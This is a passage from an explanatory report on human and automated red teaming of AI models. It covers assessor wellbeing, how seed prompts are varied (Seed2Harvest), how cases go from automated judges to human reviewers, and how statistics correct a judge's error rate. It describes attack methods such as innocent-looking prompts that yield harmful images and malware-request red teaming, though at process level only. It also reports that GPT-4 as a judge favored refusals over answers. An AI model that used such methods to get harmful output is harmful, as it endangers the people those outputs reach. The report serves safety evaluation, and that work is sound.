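Pendse and colleagues point out that confidentiality agreements typically cover the weaknesses red teamers find but may not cover their emotional reactions. An assessor who is unsure may stay silent rather than risk a lawsuit. The contract should therefore state that assessors can discuss their reactions with a doctor, a therapist or other red teamers.

Contractors may lack health insurance even when the work makes them ill. Pendse and colleagues describe a moderator who had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist. They propose a professional organization for red teamers, modeled on the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which could negotiate health coverage and paid debriefing time across companies. Until one exists, clients could pay for counseling that continues for some time after a contract ends.

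The option to skip does little to protect someone who loses money or damages their reputation by using it. One crowdworker told Qian and colleagues that part of a task was stressful but they had "no option than to complete it". Several workers wanted partial pay if they stopped because of the content. One designer agreed and said they would still use the incomplete data. Teams that hire crowdworkers can write partial pay into the task and promise not to count stopping for this reason against the worker.

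All 67 respondents to the AURA survey had access to professional support, but only 48 used it, including five of the nine red teamers. Some may not have needed it, and one red teamer did not feel affected enough to go. But Pendse and colleagues report that content moderators also avoided counselors because they feared their employer would find out or worried about traumatizing the counselor. Confidential sessions with counselors who are independent of the employer and understand the work would address these concerns better than more reminders to book an appointment.

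### What protection cannot remove

Anyone who labels harmful text has to read some of it. A preview lets assessors spend less time reading an upsetting transcript, but it still shows them part of it, and they can't judge the transcript accurately if too much is hidden. Letting assessors choose their topics also depends on their knowing what will upset them, which they may not know yet. One crowdworker did not realize that they never wanted to see anyone injured until a task showed them a violent fight.

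Assessors may become less upset as they get used to the material, but this can make them worse at the job. An AURA interviewee said that becoming "hardened" could cloud their judgment. An assessor who no longer reacts to abuse may underestimate how it would affect an ordinary reader. Rotating people out of the work may help, but the team then loses experienced assessors and exposes new ones to the material.

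However the work is scheduled, abuse is still personal to an assessor who belongs to the group it targets. Derczynski and colleagues accept that some harm will remain, so a team also has to decide how much reading its purpose justifies. An eleventh clear example may add little if the team wants to fix a known failure. But if it wants to measure how often the failure occurs, stopping as soon as it has enough examples would distort the rate.

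## Dividing the work between people and machines

A team can reduce how much its assessors read by giving people only the parts of a test that software does badly. Published designs differ mainly in whether people or software go first and in what one passes to the other.

### People discover failures and software repeats the tests

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI turns outside experts' findings into tests it can rerun. The experts record each prompt and reply, the type of harm, a risk level and their reasons for it. Staff then check each example against the company's policies. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. The experts' prompts become the starting set for an automated test, and a classifier checks whether the model now behaves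 as it should.

OpenAI used this process for its image generator DALL-E 3. Open-ended red teaming had found gaps in the safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. For some of these topics, GPT-4 wrote more prompts modeled on the red teamers' own. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or rewritten the prohibited prompts, so the test did not score the images themselves.

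Human red teamers found a risk in GPT-4o, a model that can speak, that a benchmark written for text models would not have covered. The model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, which could help with fraud. OpenAI then built a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voices.

Ahmad and colleagues do not report how many findings became tests or how often those tests caught a later failure. Some findings will not become tests. In Singapore's 2024 exercise, which also aimed to produce a benchmark, annotators rejected 40% of the replies that participants had submitted as biased.

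### People write the seeds and software varies them

In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) developed a method called Seed2Harvest for models that generate images. They started with a public competition to find innocent-looking prompts that lead to harmful images, which had produced 6,105 prompts, 3,748 of them unique. The researchers chose 1,000 of these as seeds, 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They also used the competitors' notes to sort their methods of writing prompts into seven strategies, such as changing the place that a prompt mentions.

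Four language models then each wrote five variants of every seed for every strategy. Software kept four variants that differed widely from one another from each set of 20. This would have given 1,000 × 7 × 4 = 28,000 prompts, but the language models refused some requests, so the total was 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, while the competition had taken months. Five image models then produced more than 138,000 images from the new prompts. Three classifiers scored the images and flagged the following shares.

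| Source of the prompts | NudeNet (nudity) | Stable Diffusion filter (sexual content) | Q16 (broader, including hate and violence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Software, from seeds only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Software, from strategies only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Software, from seeds and strategies | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

Quaye and colleagues describe the expanded set's success rates as comparable to those of the human prompts. The averages across the three classifiers are close (26% against 25%), but the rate rose on one classifier and fell on the other two. Q16, the only classifier meant to cover hate, violence and bias, flagged the expanded set least often. On images from the bias seeds, the filter for sexual content flagged 41% and Q16 only 6%. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the method finds more stereotypes. One of the paper's examples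 is a prompt about Friday prayers that produces only pictures of Muslims, and a classifier that scores one image at a time cannot detect that pattern.

The evidence for wider coverage is better. The number of places mentioned in the prompts rose from 58 to 535, although the expanded set was about 28 times as large. Shannon entropy, which also reflects how evenly the prompts use those places, rose from 5.28 to 7.48, equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, applies the method to three collections of prompts and reports that coverage of places and groups grew about 20-fold on average.

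Seed2Harvest's expansion step should also work for chatbots, because it uses language models to rewrite text. Its success rates don't apply to chatbots, since they depend on image models and image classifiers. A team testing a chatbot would need a judge for text and would have to extend the method to conversations, because Seed2Harvest sends only a single prompt.

Changing the place in a prompt is also a limited test for cultural harms. Software can take a prompt about South Korea's prejudice against graduates of universities outside the Seoul area and change the country to Brazil, but that doesn't mean the prejudice exists in Brazil. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that language models know some cultures poorly and that a narrow set of seeds can lead to narrow variants. People who know each place should therefore check some of the variants before a team relies on them.

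### Software sweeps widely and people examine the unclear cases

Software can also score everything first and pass the doubtful cases to people. Slack, Wang and colleagues, in *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe an early version from the data-labeling company Scale AI, which used GPT-4 to grade answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 ten times which of two answers was better, five times in each order, because graders tend to favor an answer for its position. They then measured how much the verdicts varied:

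*W* = −Σ *r* log *r*,

where *r* is the share of verdicts for each option. Ten identical verdicts give a *W* of 0. Slack and colleagues recommend sending people any case above 0.3. With natural logarithms, a split of nine to one already gives 0.33, so people would decide every case on which GPT-4 was not unanimous.

When the two answers were similar in quality, this method agreed with human judgments about 90% of the time and took about 65% of the usual annotation time. When one answer was clearly better, agreement was close to 100% and annotation took 10% of the usual time. The paper's introduction gives a more modest overall result of 86% agreement with up to 20% of the work automated. All these figures come from judging the quality of answers, not harm.

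GPT-4 was also sometimes confident and wrong. When one model refused a question and the other answered it, GPT-4 tended to prefer the refusal, while people preferred the answer. Reviewers who see only the cases where GPT-4 is uncertain will miss these mistakes. This is a serious weakness for harm testing, where a judge often has to decide whether a refusal was appropriate.

#### From generalists to experts

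Slack and colleagues also divided the search for failures into stages, testing the approach on requests for malware. A scanner sent each of 240 prompts to GPT-4 ten times. Fourteen generalist red teamers and 27 computer security experts then had conversations with the model. Some of the experts received attacks that had worked for the scanner and the generalists, to use as a starting point.

The generalists rated 80% of their attacks as successful, the highest share of any group. By their own ratings, experts who never saw an example succeeded in 46% of tasks, while experts who received examples for some tasks succeeded in 52% of the tasks that came without one. This gap is small for two groups formed from 27 people, so it is weak evidence that the examples helped.

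The experts' successes were more severe on average, again by their own ratings. The generalists' 80% is also uncertain, because 59% of their successful conversations were marked as needing expertise to judge the harm fully. A sensible division of labor would have generalists find candidates and experts confirm them, which would take fewer expert hours than having experts do both.

#### Newer versions

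*Claw-Eval* (2026), a test for AI agents, used disagreement between two automated graders, rather than one grader's uncertainty, to select cases for human review. The simpler grader could not see the steps the agent had taken. People reviewed all 27 cases in which only the fuller grader had found a problem, without knowing which grader had given which verdict. They sided with the fuller grader on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 robustness cases.

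This shows that the simpler grader missed real problems, but it doesn't show how often the fuller one misses them. Two graders can also make the same mistake, so having people review another 100 cases where the graders agreed was a good precaution.

An automated system can produce findings faster than people can check them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that its automated system ran 7,727 trials in about three hours and classified 232 findings as critical. If each finding takes three minutes to read, one person would need 11.6 hours to check those 232, almost four times as long as the run.

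### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A judge's mistakes also distort the overall rate of harm, even if people check every doubtful case. A team can correct the rate by having people read a random sample of all the outputs, including those the judge passed with confidence. With labels of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless,

estimated rate = judge's rate on all outputs + average of (human label − judge label) in the sample.

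Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples, however often the judge is wrong.

Suppose an automated judge flags 4% of 10,000 outputs as harmful. People read a random sample of 400 and find that the judge missed 8 harmful outputs and raised 2 false alarms. In that sample, the judge undercounted harmful outputs by (8 − 2) / 400 = 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 4% + 1.5% = 5.5%.

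The same paper gives the variance of the estimate. If *j* is the judge's rate on *n* outputs, and people read *k* outputs and find a share *a* of missed harms and a share *b* of false alarms, the variance is about

*j*(1 − *j*) / *n* + (*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *k*.

For the example, this is

0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000 + (0.02 + 0.005 − 0.015²) / 400 ≈ 0.000066.

The square root of the variance is about 0.0081, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.6 percentage points. People working without the judge would need about 790 readings for the same precision, so the judge saves almost half the reading. About 94% of the variance comes from the human sample, so scoring another 10,000 outputs with the judge would barely narrow the margin. More human readings or a more accurate judge would narrow it further.

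#### When the judge makes the estimate worse

A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, the judge's estimate was 6.7% when the true rate was 2%. With 400 human labels, the formula would remove that bias on average, but the margin of error would be about 2.2 points, compared with about 1.4 points for the same labels without the judge.

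A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by using the data to calculate a weight between 0 and 1 for the judge's scores. The weight is close to 0 when the scores add no useful information. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the refined method is at least as good as using the human labels alone, provided the samples are large.

That paper also tested the correction in about 3.7 million simulated trials where there was no real difference. With the correction, statistical tests produced false positives no more often than they should, even when the judge had several biases at once. Tests on the uncorrected scores did produce false positives.

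The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels, which is far too few for a rare harm. In the example with the 4% rate, the judge is wrong on 2.5% of outputs, so a sample of 15 would contain none of its mistakes 68% of the time. The correction would then be zero, and the team might wrongly conclude that its judge was accurate.

#### Why the sample must be random

The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes in the sample are typical of its mistakes elsewhere. That assumption fails if assessors choose outputs that look interesting or stop when they have found enough errors. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these corrections assumes a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier results. Newer methods let assessors use earlier findings to choose what to read next, but these methods need different formulas.

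People could instead read only the outputs that the judge flagged. In the example, the judge flags 400 of the 10,000 outputs, the same number as in the random sample. If the sample's error rates hold for all the outputs, the two choices compare as follows.

| | 400 random outputs | All 400 flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs that people read | About 22 | About 350 |
| Mistakes that people can find | Missed harms and false alarms | False alarms only |
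| Estimated rate of harm | 5.5% | 3.5% |

People who read only the flagged outputs would remove 50 false alarms but never see the 200 harmful outputs that the judge passed. They would report a lower rate than the judge's, although the true rate is higher. They would also read about 16 times as much harmful material. Reading flagged outputs is still the right choice for a team that wants examples of failures to fix.

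The correction treats human labels as the truth. If the assessors overlook a local insult, the corrected rate leaves it out too, so the sample needs to be labeled by assessors who can recognize the harm.

### Which harms go to people first

Ahmad and colleagues make the choice between manual testing and benchmarks depend on how mature and reliable the existing tests are. They find outside testers especially useful when a system is so new that nobody knows what a good benchmark would measure. Combined with the evidence on judges, cultural harms and repeated tests, this suggests a procedure for each harm on a team's list:

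1. If the harm is new, or comes from a new feature, people explore it first with open instructions.
2. If people need to know a culture, a language, a profession or the product's setting to recognize the harm, assessors with that knowledge probe the model and write down how to tell a harmful reply from a harmless one.
3. If the harm is well known, has a stable definition and matters for comparing versions of a model, the team uses a benchmark. It first checks the judge against human labels in each language it plans to test.
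4. Once people have confirmed a failure under the first or second step, software writes variants of it and the team adds them to its repeated tests.
5. After every run, people read a random sample of the replies, and the team corrects the judge's rate.

A harm can meet more than one of these conditions. For example, a benchmark can cover familiar forms of hate speech while people look for new ones, such as new slurs.

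Some risks that have moved to a benchmark should go back to people. The most obvious reason is that users report a harm the test missed. Another is a new language, user group or feature, which the old prompts and judge may not suit. A third is that, in the random sample, the judge's mistakes become clearly more frequent or the human readers start to disagree about what counts as harmful, which probably means the written definition needs work.

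A failure rate close to zero is also a reason to bring people back. It may mean that the model is safe, or that its developer has fixed only the prompts in the test. A few hours of human probing can help tell these apart. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from one point in time may not apply to an updated system, so a team should also schedule its next human exercise even if nothing seems wrong.

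### A plan for a small company

Suppose a ten-person company wants to add a chatbot to its job-search website and has $6,000 for testing. It limits each assessor to 15 hours of exposure, at most two hours a day. The prices below are invented but similar to those in published exercises.

Whether a reply demeans a particular group of applicants depends on the setting, so three assessors from some of those groups spend six hours each probing the chatbot. Testing for wrong advice about employment rights requires expertise, so an employment lawyer spends eight hours on it, including time to judge legal replies that the assessors are unsure about. The company uses free public prompts to test for ordinary insults and hate speech.

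An employee then uses software to vary the confirmed failures and adds the public prompts, for a total of 2,000 prompts. The judge flags 4% of the replies, or 80. The assessors read 400 random replies, about 16 of which the judge has flagged, and then the other 64 flagged replies. At three minutes each, the 464 replies take about 23 hours to read. Together with the 18 hours of probing, that makes about 41 hours of exposure, or about 14 for each assessor.

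| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staff time for planning and software, 6 days at $500 | $3,000 |
| Assessors' probing and reading, 42 hours at $40 | $1,680 |
| Employment lawyer, 8 hours at $100 | $800 |
| Paid briefing, breaks and debriefing, 6 hours at $40 | $240 |
| Use of the chatbot and the judge, 2,000 replies at $0.05 | $100 |
| Total | $5,820 |

If the judge makes mistakes as often as in the earlier example, the corrected rate is again 5.5%, with a margin of about 1.8 points. Without the judge, the assessors would need about 640 readings, or 32 hours, to reach the same precision. Including the probing, each assessor would spend almost 17 hours, which is over the company's limit.

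The true margin of error is wider because many of the prompts are variants of one another. The rate also applies only to these 2,000 prompts, not to real users, most of whom will never write anything similar. It covers all the harms together, and estimating a separate rate for each would require more reading.

When the company updates the chatbot, it can run the same prompts again for $100. It can't reuse the old correction, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new version. A new correction based on another 464 readings would cost about $930. Reading only 200 random replies would cost $400 but widen the margin to about 2.3 points.

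The budget does not cover expert testing for one serious harm. A user who has just lost a job may mention suicide, and the company cannot also afford a clinician to judge the chatbot's replies. It could run public prompts on self-harm as a first check and have the chatbot direct such users to a crisis line instead of advising them. If the company later wants the chatbot to hold these conversations, it should pay for clinical review first.

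### The objection about the worst material

One objection to mixed designs is that filtering concentrates harmful text in what people read. In the company's plan, 56 of the 64 flagged replies outside the random sample are harmful, compared with 22 of the 400 replies in the sample. If assessors read both sets in mixed order, about one reply in six is harmful, compared with seven in eight if they read only flagged replies. Mixing makes each hour easier, but assessors read slightly more harmful replies in total, 78 instead of 70.

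Ahmad and colleagues answer the objection by saying they expect better automated methods to reduce the total time people spend reviewing unpleasant content and to free them for the most valuable work. Content moderation provides some support for this. According to the online magazine DESIblitz, TikTok's executives claim that the number of graphic videos staff viewed fell by 60% after the company introduced automated systems.

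That figure is weak evidence about individual workers because it comes from the company and counts videos viewed by the whole staff. TikTok has put several hundred British trust and safety jobs at risk as it moves to AI-assisted moderation, according to The Express Tribune's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025). If the workforce also shrank by 60%, each remaining moderator would see as many graphic videos as before.

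Automation can also give people more harmless content to review. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* mentions concerns that moderation systems wrongly flag acceptable posts, especially on LGBTQ+ topics or from marginalized creators, which adds to moderators' workload. An automated judge that raises many false alarms would add to assessors' workload too. The paper favors having software handle obvious violations and people decide the difficult cases. This spares people from reviewing routine abuse but leaves them with the cases that take longest to decide.

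A team can limit how much severe material assessors read, separately from limiting their hours. When the team only needs a count of harms, it can also let software classify the obvious ones without a human reading them, but it still needs a random sample to check that the software was right.

### How teams lose skill

The second objection is that assessors' expertise may be lost. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* draws a parallel with social media companies, which automated moderation to cut costs and process more posts. Moderators had to work faster without more support, and many left. The paper points out that moderators develop specialist knowledge over time, for example about terrorist content, which a company loses when they leave.

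Assessors who stay may also lose skill. Teams automate the easy cases first, and those are the cases new assessors learn on. Meanwhile, Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need more knowledge to judge the replies of more capable models and more effort to provoke failures in them. None of these sources measures a loss of skill among red teamers, but a team would probably not notice one until it needed people to examine something new.

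One response is to use automation to train new assessors. The same paper suggests giving them examples that become gradually more severe, to prepare them for the material. It also proposes using software to generate variations of prompts written by experts, which leaves the inventive work to people. The random sample can also help, since it gives beginners ordinary replies to judge and a regular chance to compare their verdicts with a colleague's.

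#### Proposals at the CHI 2026 workshop

Researchers and practitioners took up this problem in April 2026 at a workshop in Barcelona, part of the human-computer interaction conference CHI. In their outline for the event, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, describe the central tension as how to scale up red teaming while protecting human expertise and wellbeing. They suggest three kinds of support:

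- Libraries of scenarios would save each team from inventing its own situations to test, much as shared risk cards do for harms.
- Role prompts for red teamers could describe the kind of user to play. They might also spare people some of the burden of inventing a malicious character, although a written role can still be distressing to act out.
- Calibration methods would keep automated work in line with expert judgment. The correction with a random sample is one such method.

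These were starting points for discussion, not tested tools.

*Scaling Human-Centered AI Red Teaming*, a workshop statement of interest by Han and E, argues that organizations should treat red teaming as a way to train people as well as to find failures. Han and E warn that focusing on automation and speed can lead to shallow tests and overconfidence in a system's safety. They would add feedback, time for reflection and progressively harder tasks, using established methods from research on learning.

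The statement has no data on red teamers, and such training takes paid hours that a small team may not have. But a team can cheaply check whether its assessors are learning. Every few months, new assessors and an expert could label the same 50 random replies without seeing each other's verdicts. If their agreement does not improve, the team can change the training or send more of the difficult cases to the expert.
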